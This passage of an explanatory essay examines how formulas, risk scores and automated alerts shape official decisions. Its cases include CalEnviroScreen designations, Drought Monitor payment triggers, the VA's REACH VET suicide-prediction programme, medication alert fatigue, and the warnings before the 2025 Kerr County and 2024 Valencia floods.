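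Across the combinations, 16.1% of all tracts, or about 1,300, could gain or lose designation. Replacing the percentiles alone changed the status of 5.3%. Percentiles compress extreme values. For the typical indicator, the 80th percentile is 0.6 standard deviations above the 60th and the 99th is 2.6 above the 80th, yet the two gaps count almost equally in the score. A tract with exceptionally dirty air therefore gains little over one with merely bad air. OEHHA considers this an advantage because it wants to find places with many burdens rather than one extreme burden.

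Multiplication also favours tracts that score fairly high on both halves. Huynh and colleagues give the example of a tract with 9.2 for pollution and 4.3 for population, which misses the cut-off, and another with 6.5 and 6.1, which meets it. The products are 39.56 and 39.65. If the tool averaged the two scores instead, the first tract would rank higher, with 6.75 against 6.3.

The ranking is steadier at the very top. At the 95th percentile, a tract's position could vary by 18 percentile ranks across plausible models, compared with 44 at the 75th percentile, where CalEPA sets its cutoff. August and colleagues think the results are most useful for identifying communities that score highly, but the designation requires a yes-or-no decision in a part of the ranking that is much less certain.

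A better formula wouldn't settle who ought to benefit, because whoever picks the health indicators is also choosing between groups, whether or not they intend to. Adding more health conditions, which seems sensible, would reduce the influence of low birth weight. Low birth weight disproportionately affects Black infants, so tracts with large Black populations would lose designation. Using survey data on chronic lung disease instead of emergency visits for asthma would help tracts where at least 30% of residents were born abroad.

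Huynh and colleagues compared tracts just above and just below the cut-off in version 3.0 and estimated that designation increased a tract's funding by 104% (95% confidence interval 62% to 145%). They put the total effect at $2.08 billion over four years. This figure is less certain than the percentage because it applies an effect measured near the cut-off to all 2,007 designated tracts. The researchers also had to make assumptions about how to divide funds that the state had recorded only by assembly district.

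Huynh told CalMatters in 2026 that composite scores are for exploring data and that nobody should base decisions on them. But the law requires CalEPA to name communities. If officials picked them without a formula, they would still make the same value judgements, and outsiders would find it much harder to test the results as Huynh's team did.

One remedy is to accept designations from more than one version of the model. Huynh and colleagues calculated that CalEPA's decision to honour designations from both version 4.0 and the previous version cut the model's sensitivity by 40.7%. The 436 tracts carried over in 2026 are another example of this approach. The drawback is that more communities share the reserved money.

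### The removal of EJScreen

The federal government had its own environmental justice map, EJScreen, which combined measures of pollution with census data on poverty and race. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took it offline on 5 February 2025, according to *EPA Removes EJScreen from Its Website* (2025), a notice from EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data. WBUR (2025) reported that by August the government had removed at least 16 tools related to the environment, health and equity. Public interest groups sued over EJScreen, but a federal judge dismissed the case on 13 March 2026 because the groups lacked standing, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Removed EJ Screen from Its Website*.

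People can still use a copy. Public Environmental Data Partners' *Reimagining A New Future For Environmental Justice Tools* (2026) describes workshops on how people were using the federal tools the group had rebuilt and what should come next. A copy may be almost as good as the original for a resident who wants to know about local pollution, at least until the data become outdated, but it is less help to someone who relied on EPA officials consulting the map.

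In 2023 EPA adopted a rule that let it speed up a request for government records if a community urgently needed information about disproportionate environmental harm. EPA used EJScreen to work out which requests qualified. According to *EPA Proposed Revision to FOIA Rule* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, EPA proposed to end the practice in January 2026, partly on the ground that its staff spent too much time evaluating requests without EJScreen, which EPA itself had removed. EPA also cited an executive order against diversity programmes, so it might well have proposed the change even if it had kept the tool.

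EPA's 2023 records rule set out its test in words, so an official could apply it without a map, though more slowly. Similarly, CalEPA would still have to identify disadvantaged communities if CalEnviroScreen disappeared. But CalEPA's duty comes from a statute, which it can't repeal, while EPA wrote its own rule and can propose to withdraw it. Many state tools may be no more secure than EJScreen. The review *Encoding Justice with Data* found that several were temporarily unavailable or lacked accessible documentation, and concluded that such tools are vulnerable to changes in political leadership.

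### The US Drought Monitor

CalEnviroScreen applies a fixed formula, and officials use their judgement to choose the formula and the cut-off. With the US Drought Monitor, experts also use judgement to produce the map itself, redrawing it each week and deciding where each category of drought begins and ends. The categories run from D0 (abnormally dry) through D2 (severe drought) and D3 (extreme drought) to D4 (exceptional drought).

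Anyone can look at the map and draw their own conclusions, but for one farm programme the categories have fixed consequences. The Livestock Forage Disaster Program compensates farmers who lose grazing to drought. U.S. Drought Monitor's *Drought Monitor Triggers* gives the scale, which applies to drought in a county during its grazing period:

| Drought category and duration | Monthly payments |
|---|---|
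| D2 for at least 4 weeks | 1 |
| D2 for at least 7 out of 8 weeks | 2 |
| D3 at any time | 3 |
| D3 for at least 4 weeks | 4 |
| D4 at any time | 4 |
| D4 for at least 4 weeks | 5 |

A rancher gets nothing for three weeks of D2, but qualifies for three payments if the experts move the county to D3 for just one of those weeks. In a borderline week, the experts' view of whether a drought is severe or extreme can affect the rancher's income more than anything the local farm office does.

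Local officials have little discretion over whether a drought qualifies. County committees can accept drought applications only after the national office notifies them of a qualifying drought, according to *Disaster Assistance for 2026 Livestock Forage Losses*, a notice in the Alliance Times-Herald to farmers in two Nebraska counties. The Farm Service Agency, which runs the programme, also publishes *Weekly LFP Program Eligibility Maps and Table*, which lists eligible counties based on drought intensity, grazing periods and types of forage. Farmers must still apply and document their losses, and local staff must check that the livestock and land qualify. But officials can't award a drought payment under this programme if the county has only reached D1, even if the ranch is parched.

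The people who draw the map don't decide what payments each category triggers. Farmers used to need eight consecutive weeks of D2 for a single payment. DTN's *Safety Net Programs Expand for Drought* (2026) reports that a new law reduced this to four from 1 January 2026. A county with five consecutive weeks of D2 in its grazing period now qualifies, even if the experts draw the drought as they would have before.

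The Drought Monitor's website also has a calculator that uses the map and a county's grazing period to estimate whether farmers there qualify for aid. According to U.S. Drought Monitor, the estimate doesn't guarantee aid. A favourable result therefore doesn't entitle a farmer to payments, although the map itself can trigger months of them.

### The STORM dashboard and the duty to review

An agency can also require officials to look at a case without telling them what to do about it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) did this with the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM), a dashboard for clinicians whose patients take prescription opioids. A model uses each patient's medical record to predict the risk of events such as an overdose or a suicide attempt. *Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout of a Veterans Affairs national opioid risk management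 initiative* describes the dashboard as a set of web-based reports.

The VA updates the scores daily. Next to each score, the dashboard lists the patient's risk factors and shows whether staff have documented precautions such as supplying naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. It also covers other ways to treat pain, such as physical therapy. If nothing else were required, a clinician could ignore the dashboard, or look at a high score and decide that the current prescription was still best.

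In March 2018 the VA told its medical centres to review the cases of all patients whose risk scores were in the top 1%. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* describes how the VA randomly varied this requirement. Half the centres received a notice that also promised extra support and oversight if they failed to complete a set percentage of reviews. The VA then randomly assigned each centre to extend the reviews to the top 5% either nine or 15 months after the notice, which created four groups of centres.

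Clinicians at both groups of centres had the dashboard throughout, so the trial could separate the effect of the duty to review cases from that of the tool. A year after the notice, centres in the earlier group had to review patients whose scores were in the top 3%, but centres in the later group didn't. Apart from chance, any difference between the groups in how such patients fared would come from this duty. Comparing the two kinds of notice would also show whether the prospect of oversight made a difference.

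*Learning health systems* lists reduced opioid prescribing among the evaluation's main outcomes. The design indicates that the VA's leaders were unwilling to rely on clinicians opening the dashboard unprompted, since they required case reviews and, for half the centres, added consequences for doing too few. The design alone is not evidence that the requirement led to more reviews or prevented deaths.

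The duty left treatment to the clinicians, who could finish a review without changing the prescription. It mainly limited their choice of which patients to spend time on. Because the VA set the threshold as a share of patients rather than a level of risk, the top 1% would still need reviews if every patient became safer. Extending the duty to the top 5% meant about five times as many cases. Under a target for completed reviews, a centre gets as much credit for a hurried review as for a careful one.

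## Automated alerts to clinicians

The designers of an automated alert choose in advance which clinician receives it and when. The clinician can still do nothing, but the system keeps a record of the message, and someone may later ask why the clinician didn't act.

According to VA OIG's *Review of Care Provided to a Patient Who Died by Suicide* (2026), colleagues rather than software notified a veteran's primary care clinician in Marion, Illinois, of the veteran's five falls in about 18 months. Local policy required the clinician to assess the patient's mobility and risk of falling, and the inspectors faulted the clinician for not doing so. The clinician had assumed that back pain was causing the falls and that a neurologist would look for other causes, but the neurologist didn't.

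Mental health staff had also failed to pass on reports of five of the seven falls the patient told them about. Software could have sent those reports automatically, but it wouldn't have corrected the belief that somebody else was dealing with the problem.

### Five design settings

The designer of an alert decides what triggers it, who receives it, whether it interrupts the recipient's work, what reply the recipient must give, and what happens if they don't reply. Two alerts can differ on all five points. REACH VET is the VA's programme for patients at high risk of suicide, and drug-interaction alerts warn about combinations of medicines.

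| Setting | REACH VET | Typical drug-interaction alert |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Top 0.1% of risk scores at each facility | Two drugs that a database lists as interacting |
| Recipient | A coordinator, who notifies the patient's clinician | Whoever is prescribing or dispensing |
| Interruption | None | A message appears during the task |
| Required reply | Review the patient's care, try to contact them, and write a note | Change the order or override the alert, often with a reason |
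| If nobody replies | Care continues as before, but managers can see the unfinished steps | The order waits |

A message to one named doctor gives that doctor a clear task, but when a message goes to a whole team, and even more so to the public, each recipient can leave it to someone else. What the system does when an alert goes unanswered matters most when the recipient is busy. Suppose a hospital's system sends a high NEWS2 score to a doctor who is in the operating theatre. The system could alert a colleague after ten minutes, or it could do nothing, leaving the patient to wait until the doctor next checks for messages.

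### The arithmetic of rare events

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 patients have a dangerous condition, and a test catches 80% of cases but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It finds 8 of the 10 cases and also flags about 500 of the other 9,990 patients. Staff therefore receive about 508 alerts, of which only 8 (1.6%) are right, so a clinician who dismissed them all unread would be correct 98% of the time.

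Moving the threshold exchanges false alarms for missed cases. These are invented but plausible figures for the same test at three thresholds, if each alert takes ten minutes to check:

| Threshold | Cases caught | Others wrongly flagged | Alerts | Alerts that are right | Cases missed | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 1% | 105 | 4.8% | 5 | 17.5 hours |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 508 | 1.6% | 2 | 85 hours |
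| Low | 90% | 15% | 1,508 | 0.6% | 1 | 251 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds three more cases, with about 134 extra alerts for each. Lowering it again finds one more case and adds 1,000 alerts. That might be worthwhile if staff only have to glance at a chart, but not if each alert leads to a risky procedure.

### How REACH VET chooses patients

The VA introduced REACH VET nationally in 2017. Once a month, a model estimates each patient's risk of dying by suicide in the next 30 days. According to *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the model in use at the time covered veterans who had received VA care in the past two years and used 61 variables from health records, including diagnoses and previous suicide attempts. The VA had cut these from 381 in the first version. The VA flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest estimated risk at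 each facility, which came to between 16 and 46 patients at the seven facilities GAO studied in June 2021.

*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) applied the model to records from five months of 2018. In an average month, the model scored 6.28 million patients and flagged 6,276. An average of 179 patients died by suicide within 30 days, and only 3.4 of them had been flagged. The VA flags 35 times as many patients as die by suicide in a month, so even a perfect model would have been right about only 2.8% of the patients it flagged.

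The model looks more useful if the outcome includes suicide attempts as well as deaths. About 325 of the flagged patients (5.2%) attempted or died by suicide within 30 days, but they were only about 15% of all patients who did so.

Some researchers think predictions like these shouldn't guide care. Scimex (2025), a science news service, reports that Matthew Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and found machine learning too inaccurate for screening or for prioritising high-risk patients. The objection is weaker in the VA's case because suicidal patients outside the top 0.1% still receive care under its clinical guideline, as Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) point out in *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*.

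The same effort might also do more good elsewhere. In Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor who helped refine the model, suggests applying a different model to recently hospitalised patients. His research indicates that this would identify three times as many of the people who go on to die by suicide.

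The VA could also lower its threshold. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, scored patients from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed. Among 36,602 patients who entered the top 0.1%, 92 died by suicide within six months, or one in 398. Among 47,110 who reached only the next 0.2%, 86 died, or one in 548. Including both groups would have more than doubled the number of patients to contact and covered nearly twice as many deaths. Risk declines too gradually here for the VA to choose a cut-off from the data alone, so it also has to consider how many patients its staff can follow up.

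### What the coordinator and clinician must do

REACH VET relies on a person to pass on the alert. The software lists flagged veterans on a dashboard, and a coordinator at each facility must open it, find a suitable clinician for each newly flagged veteran, notify that clinician, and record the notification. VA guidance gives the coordinator a week to do this. The clinician then has another week to check the veteran's record for gaps in care (such as missed appointments), contact the veteran to discuss their raised risk and options for more care, and write a note.

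The clinician must do the review and try to contact the veteran, but chooses what treatment to offer, if any. If the model flags the same veteran again in a later month, the clinician decides whether to get in touch again. This exception applies to most identifications. GAO counted 351,234 identifications between February 2017 and June 2021, but they concerned only 98,814 veterans, so 72% were repeats. The model flagged more than 1,400 veterans over 20 times each.

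Officials at all seven facilities told GAO that they already knew most of the flagged veterans. Staff can still learn from the alerts, because they can know a patient without knowing that the patient is at risk. About 76% of the veterans the model identified had no earlier warning of high suicide risk on their record.

Managers can see on the dashboard which steps staff have completed. McCarthy and colleagues found that in March 2017 clinicians reviewed the care of 46% of flagged patients and tried to contact 43%. By December 2018 the figures were 88% and 86%, and VA officials told GAO that both had reached 99% by June 2022. These figures come from notes in patients' records, which show that a clinician reported a review but not how much thought went into it. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to follow up with veterans who didn't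 respond.

### Whether REACH VET helped patients

McCarthy and colleagues, most of whom worked for the VA, studied 173,313 patients without a randomised control group. A simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the programme's benefits, because patients enter the top tier when their records look worst and many would improve without any help.

The researchers therefore used a "triple differences" design. They measured how patients changed from the six months before entering the top 0.1% to the six months after. They subtracted the change among patients in the next 0.2%, whom the programme didn't cover. They then subtracted the same difference for 2014 and 2015, when nobody was acting on the scores.

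For example, the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points in the top tier and 4 points in the next, a gap of 6. Before the programme, the falls were 7 and 3 points, a gap of 4. The estimated effect is therefore a 2-point reduction. When the researchers adjusted only for age and sex, it grew to 5 points. Such a large change is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than its size.

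The adjusted results for the main outcomes were:

| Outcome over six months | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Patients with a recorded suicide attempt | 5 percentage points lower |
| Patients with a new safety plan, among those without a recent one | 8 percentage points higher |
| Mental health admissions per patient | 0.08 fewer |
| Days with an emergency department visit, per patient | 0.03 fewer |
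| Completed outpatient appointments per patient | 0.31 more |
| Share of appointments missed | 1 percentage point lower |
| Scheduled outpatient appointments | No significant change |
| Outpatient mental health visits | No significant change |
| Deaths by suicide | No significant change |
| Deaths from all causes | No significant change |

Closer attention to flagged patients may have led staff to record attempts they would otherwise have missed, in which case the true reduction was larger. But most outcomes were already trending slightly differently in the groups before the VA flagged anyone, and the design may not have fully removed these differences.

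A follow-up with more patients and a longer period also found no effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, analysed 266,246 observations. After 24 months, the estimated suicide risk was 8% lower with the programme, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 24% higher. The estimates at six and 12 months showed a higher risk with the programme, also without statistical significance. The researchers calculate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would require about 1.4 million patients. The results of these studies are therefore consistent with the programme preventing some suicides or none.

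### The 2025 revision

The VA switched to a new model, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025, according to McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* slides. A year earlier, the Fuller Project, a news organisation, had reported that the previous model gave more weight to being a white man than to risks that mainly affect women. In The Markup's *VA Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm to Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), a VA official says the agency had considered military sexual trauma but left it out because other variables predicted suicide better.

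That reasoning makes sense for accuracy across all patients, but it can disadvantage a minority of patients. Only 7% of the patients in McCarthy and colleagues' study were women, so a factor that matters greatly to women may add little to a model's overall accuracy. Version 2.0 includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, and no longer uses race or ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

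The new model, version 2.0, is also much larger. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes 650 predictors, data on more than 7 million veterans, and "ensemble" methods, which combine several models. It reports that the new model identifies cases better and performs equitably across demographic groups. But clinicians may find it harder to work out why a patient is on the list. The evaluations of attempts and deaths both concern the old model.

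### How often clinicians dismiss medication alerts

A REACH VET notice arrives once a month and can wait a few days, but medication alerts appear while a clinician is choosing a drug. In many hospitals, clinicians override nearly all of these medication alerts. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts for inpatients at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023.

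Other systems have much lower override rates. In *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, another Saudi study, doctors overrode 22% of medication alerts in emergency care, 26% for inpatients and 29% for outpatients.

A count of overrides does not distinguish sound decisions from alert fatigue. An override can be sound if, for example, the patient has taken both drugs safely for years or the benefit outweighs the risk. In alert fatigue, clinicians have received so many irrelevant messages that they start dismissing them without considering what they say. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* links high override rates to low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases.

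The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts help a little in interpreting the overrides. In Medina, the most common were "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%) and "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27%). If the doctors did what they said, in many of these overrides they followed the alert's advice while keeping the drug. But selecting a reason may also be the quickest way to dismiss the alert, and it does not prove that anyone monitored the patient.

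A better test is whether clinicians treat serious and trivial alerts differently. In the allergy study, they overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of other alerts, so they barely distinguished between them. There were 11 alerts per patient on average, which makes fatigue a likely explanation, although many alerts may have concerned drugs the patients were known to tolerate.

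Clinicians were far more selective in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, which studied alerts warning that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. They overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). The rate was 60% for patients who had taken such painkillers before, but only 4% for those who hadn't. Clinicians were also less likely to override alerts for patients with the slowest metabolism. This suggests that they considered the patient's history, though a previous prescription doesn't guarantee that the drug is safe.

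### Interrupting less often

If the system had not sent alerts about patients who had taken the painkillers before, the number of alerts would have fallen from 2,361 to 949, and the number of overrides from 882 to 37. But clinicians had accepted 567 of the alerts that would have disappeared, and without those alerts some patients might have received a less suitable drug.

A hospital could instead move less serious warnings to a side panel, where they wouldn't interrupt anyone. Clinicians would then have to remember to check the panel, as with a web tool. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions* notes that clinicians typically prefer alerts to tools that require them to look up interactions themselves, so the panel might suit minor warnings better than dangerous ones.

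## Weather warnings and the officials who must act on them

A flash flood warning in the United States passes from software to a federal forecaster, through more software, and then to county officials, who decide whether to sound a siren or clear a campsite. Unlike a medication alert, a flood warning goes to everyone in an area at once, including officials who may be asleep.

### From the radar to the phone

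The first steps are automatic. A weather radar measures the echo from falling rain, and software converts the echo to a rainfall rate. The National Weather Service has long used this formula for summer storms:

Z = 300 × R^1.4

Z is the strength of the echo and R is the rainfall in millimetres an hour. An echo of 100,000 gives 63 mm an hour, and an echo half as strong gives 39 mm. Hail reflects strongly and can make the estimate too high, so newer software also uses other radar signals and rain gauges. River forecasters estimate how much rain would make small streams flood, and the software highlights places where the rainfall exceeds that amount.

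A forecaster at one of 122 local offices then decides whether to issue a warning. The forecaster outlines the area, decides the wording and chooses a tag for the expected damage. After that, distribution is automatic. The Federal Emergency Management Agency runs the system that carries warnings to phones, radio and television, but it does not review or approve them, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026).

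| Step | Who or what performs it | Automatic or human |
|---|---|---|
| Measure rain and river levels | Radar and gauges | Automatic |
| Estimate rainfall and compare it with flood guidance | Software | Automatic |
| Decide whether to warn, and choose the area, wording and tag | Federal forecaster | Human |
| Send the warning to phones, radio and television | Alert system, according to the tag | Automatic |
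| Sound sirens, send local messages, close roads, order evacuations | City and county officials | Human |

A basic flash flood warning goes to weather radio and television, but only a warning tagged "considerable" or "catastrophic" triggers a phone alert, according to *Wireless Emergency Alerts for flash flooding reserved for most life-threatening events* from NOAA, the weather service's parent agency. HSToday, a homeland security news site, attributes the restriction to frequent complaints, many from people whose phones had woken them at night.

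The tags on thunderstorm warnings depend on numbers. The National Weather Service sends a phone alert for a thunderstorm only when it expects winds of at least 80 mph or hail at least 2.75 inches across. The tags on flash flood warnings are defined in words ("considerable" means significantly life-threatening), which leaves the forecaster more discretion.

The Austin/San Antonio office, which covers Kerr County in the Texas Hill Country, used that discretion to get round the restriction. Because the area floods so easily, the office labeled every flash flood warning at least "considerable", so that phones would always ring. More people would get the warnings, but county officials could no longer tell from the tag whether forecasters thought a particular flood was worse than usual.

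### The Texas flood of July 2025

Early on 4 July 2025, a flood on the Guadalupe River killed 117 people in Kerr County, 37 of them children. The times given below for federal actions come from the inspector general. Most of the times for local actions come from testimony to state legislators, which The Texas Tribune (2025) reported.

| Time | Federal warnings and the river | Local events |
|---|---|---|
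| 3 July, 1:18 p.m. | Flood watch, with no phone alert | The county's emergency coordinator is off sick |
| 4 July, 1:14 a.m. | First flash flood warning; phones ring | |
| 2:53 | | A caller near Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp, reports high water |
| About 3:00 | River reaches flood stage at Hunt | |
| 3:19 and 3:33 | River flood warnings, which do not go to phones | By 3:30 a family is on a roof, asking for rescue by air |
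| 3:35 | Forecasters extend the flash flood warning; phones ring | |
| 3:38–3:43 | Forecasters call the county five times without getting through | |
| 3:57 | | Camp Mystic asks for evacuation |
| 4:03 | Flash flood emergency for the Hunt area; phones ring | |
| 4:22 | | A fire chief asks for a local phone message; a sergeant approves it a minute later |
| 4:32 | Forecasters reach the sheriff's office | |
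| About 5:00 | | The local message goes out |
| 5:10 | River at Hunt reaches 37.5 feet, the gauge's last reading | |
| About 5:30 | | The coordinator wakes |
| 5:34 | Flash flood emergency for the river from Hunt through Kerrville; phones ring | |
| 6:19 | Forecasters reach the coordinator | |

County Judge Rob Kelly, who heads the county's emergency management, was asleep at a house near Austin and woke between 5 and 6 a.m. William Thomas, the coordinator, was ill at home and woke when a city official phoned his wife. Thomas testified that supervisors and the sheriff's leadership knew he was off duty, according to CBS News' *Kerr County emergency official says he was sick and asleep*. Sheriff Larry Leitha heard about the flood at 4:20 but did not immediately try to reach Kelly. Leitha told legislators there had been "no time for formal orders".

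Thomas said the data had given no clear sign of a catastrophe, and that the forecasts were much like earlier ones after which nothing serious had happened. According to ABC News (2025), Kelly testified that the weather service had forecast no imminent extreme weather, and legislators replied by listing the watches and warnings it had issued.

None of those warnings required a particular official to act. Under the county's disaster plan, which The Texas Tribune obtained, the judge and the mayor give general guidance, and either the coordinator or the city manager directs the response. After a flood watch, readiness actions "may include" closer monitoring and checks on known trouble spots. After a flash flood warning, officials can start informing the public and evacuating low ground. Unlike clinicians in the VA's REACH VET programme, officials in Kerr County did not have to acknowledge the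 1:14 warning, so nobody could see that the people in charge had missed it.

The unanswered calls also left the forecasters without anyone on the ground to confirm what the radar showed. They wanted that confirmation because there was no river gauge upstream of Hunt on the South Fork, where Camp Mystic stands. Without it, they declared the emergency using only radar and rain gauges.

The local phone message was delayed for a different reason. An official had approved it, but no one was free to send it. The county uses CodeRED, a service that sends texts and recorded calls to people who have signed up. When the fire chief asked for a message telling Hunt residents to find higher ground, the dispatcher said a supervisor had to approve it, according to a recording that CBS News reviewed. The supervisor took a minute to approve the message, but sending it took another 40. Two dispatchers were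 on duty that night, and people across the county made more than 400 calls for help, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

The federal phone alerts also left much to recipients' judgment. The full 4:03 warning included the words "SEEK HIGHER GROUND NOW!", but the phone version did not. It advised people not to travel unless they were fleeing an area subject to flooding or were under an evacuation order. The county had not ordered an evacuation, so a family in a riverside cabin had to work out for themselves whether they were in an area subject to flooding.

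### How much time there was

A few days after the flood, The Texas Tribune's *Weather warnings gave officials a 3 hour, 21 minute window* (2025) measured the time from the first flash flood warning to the first reports of flooding at low-lying water crossings. Later testimony suggests that officials had far less time. By the Tribune's measure, the window ended at 4:35, more than an hour after the family had climbed onto the roof. The call from near Camp Mystic came 99 minutes after the warning.

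The weather service estimated that Hunt had 106 minutes' notice, against a goal of 65, and that Kerrville, about 9.5 miles downstream, had only 26, counted from the 5:34 warning. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published these estimates. NOAA objected that the 65-minute goal is an average for all warnings, not a test of any single one, and that the local office had averaged 99 minutes across 43 flash floods that week. The inspector general replied that an average would hide how little notice some communities got.

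At Camp Mystic, 27 girls and an adult died. According to the Miami Herald's *Texas's Camp Mystic had no evacuation plans on night of deadly floods*, the Texas Legislature's report of June 2026 found that there would have been time to evacuate the cabins if the camp had had the plans and training that state law required. Kerr County Lead, a local news site, points out that the lead investigator had not consulted a meteorologist. That matters more for any estimate of when staff should have recognised the danger than for the finding about plans.

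The evidence on the county officials is mixed. The local office put the "considerable" tag on every flash flood warning, so the tag on the first warning could not have shown them that this flood was exceptional. The first message that did so was the emergency issued at 4:03 a.m., when people were already in the water. But officials in neighbouring Kendall County acted before they were certain. A state official had told their coordinator to watch for heavy overnight rain. The coordinator was up at midnight with an "uneasy feeling", stayed in touch with the sheriff's office and opened the emergency operations centre at 4 a.m. In Comfort, a Kendall County town where everyone survived, firefighters set off a siren (Lauer, 2025, *A small Texas community where everyone survived flooding has sirens*). Comfort is downstream of Kerrville, so it had hours more than Hunt to respond.

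### The Valencia flood of October 2024

On 29 October 2024, a storm of the kind Spaniards call a *dana* caused floods that killed about 230 people. Officials in Valencia were in a meeting during the emergency. The regional government was responsible for sending ES-Alert, the alarm that rings on every phone in an area, and two national bodies, the weather agency and the river basin authority, supplied the information.

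| Time | Warnings and river readings | Regional and local action |
|---|---|---|
| About 7:30 a.m. | Weather agency issues a red warning, its highest level | |
| Shortly after noon | Gauge in the Poyo ravine shows 264 cubic metres a second | Regional emergency centre issues a flood alert to town halls |
| About 4:15 p.m. | Flow has fallen below 30 | |
| 5:00 | | Regional emergency committee meets |
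| About 6:40 | | Mayor of Carlet tells residents to go upstairs |
| 6:43 | Automatic email reports 1,686 cubic metres a second in the ravine | |
| 8:11 | | First ES-Alert goes to phones |

The 6:43 email, sent 88 minutes before the phone alert went out, contained only a flow measurement. A hydrologist would see at once that it was more than six times the noon figure. Someone in a crowded meeting who was worrying about a dam elsewhere would have to open the email, know that the ravine runs through densely built suburbs, and work out that a phone alert was the right response.

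Carlos Mazón, the regional president at the time, accused the basin authority of an information blackout because it had sent no message about the ravine in the two and a half hours before 6:43. The authority answered that the gauge's readings were on its public website throughout. Both statements can be true, and between messages the region had only a web tool to rely on.

The phone alert advised people to avoid travelling in the province. Many of the victims were in ground-floor homes and garages, where the useful advice was to go upstairs. *Una alcaldesa del PP presume ante la jueza de haber alertado* (Marco, 2026) reports that Laura Sáez, the mayor of Carlet, had given that advice an hour and a half before the regional alert, which didn't include it. Carlet is on a different river, so Sáez wasn't acting on the reading from the Poyo, but her example shows that a local official could reach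 the right conclusion that evening without a better algorithm.

The courts are still deciding who was responsible. RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the judge leading the criminal investigation found "clear indications" that two officials could have prevented deaths in La Torre, on the edge of Valencia city. They were Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister in charge of emergencies, and Emilio Argüeso, Pradas's deputy for emergencies. *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso* (Barrionuevo, 2026) reports that the judge believes an alert telling people to go to upper floors could have saved lives. The judge's finding is not a verdict, and Pradas's defence has been that technical staff were in operational control.

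In a submission reported in September 2026, Mazón told the judge that the president had no direct responsibility for the emergency, and denied both holding back the alert and that its lateness affected the deaths, according to Barrionuevo (2026), in *Mazón vuelve a lavarse las manos con la DANA*. Diari La Veu's *La jutgessa sosté que la “tesi exculpatòria” de Mazón inculpa Pradas* (2026) reported that the judge responded that this defence incriminates Pradas. Because Mazón is a member of the regional parliament, only a higher court can investigate him. El Plural's *La Fiscalía estudia si Mazón cometió un delito de falso testimonio* (2026) reported that this court declined to do so on 16 March 2026, and that prosecutors were considering whether his evidence to the national parliament amounted to false testimony.

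No rule required a phone alert when the Poyo reached a given flow. The judge reasons that Pradas and Argüeso had a duty to act because of the posts they held. Officials who receive only a measurement may therefore have wide discretion and still face prosecution for how they used it.

### What changed by July 2026

The Guadalupe flooded again in July 2026, and at Comfort the river rose slightly higher than the year before. Two people died across Texas. The weather service hadn't changed how it issued warnings, according to The Texas Tribune's *Key differences spared Texas lives in second straight July flood* (2026), but local officials had more tools and used them. Kerr County sent four alerts to all phones in the affected areas and the city of Kerrville sent one. Neither had sent any in 2025. The river authority sounded three of its six new sirens. Crews used its new dashboard of rainfall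 and river levels to plan evacuations and close bridges, and Kerrville's mayor said this "saved lives yesterday, without a doubt".

The mayor may be right, but the comparison can't prove it. The 2026 rain fell over several days and often in daylight, and less of it fell in the narrow valleys around Hunt, where the earlier damage was worst. There was no holiday weekend to fill the campsites, and people remembered the previous year.

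The dashboard also misled at least one person. *What another Texas flood revealed about the state's warning system* (Mallonee, 2026) reports that Paul Welch, who lives by the river near Comfort, checked the dashboard at midnight, found the readings reassuring and went to bed. Four hours later a neighbour phoned to tell him to get out. The river had risen 25 feet four miles upstream.

Other counties still relied on federal alerts. *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* (Keller and Boone, 2026) found no local phone alerts in the records for Uvalde County, which the flood hit hard, although agencies there may have used other channels. Legislators have paid for sirens and tightened the rules for camps, but a bill to require minimum training for emergency coordinators failed (Foxhall, 2026, *A year after deadly floods, Texas lawmakers haven’t addressed training*).

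### Who should take the last step

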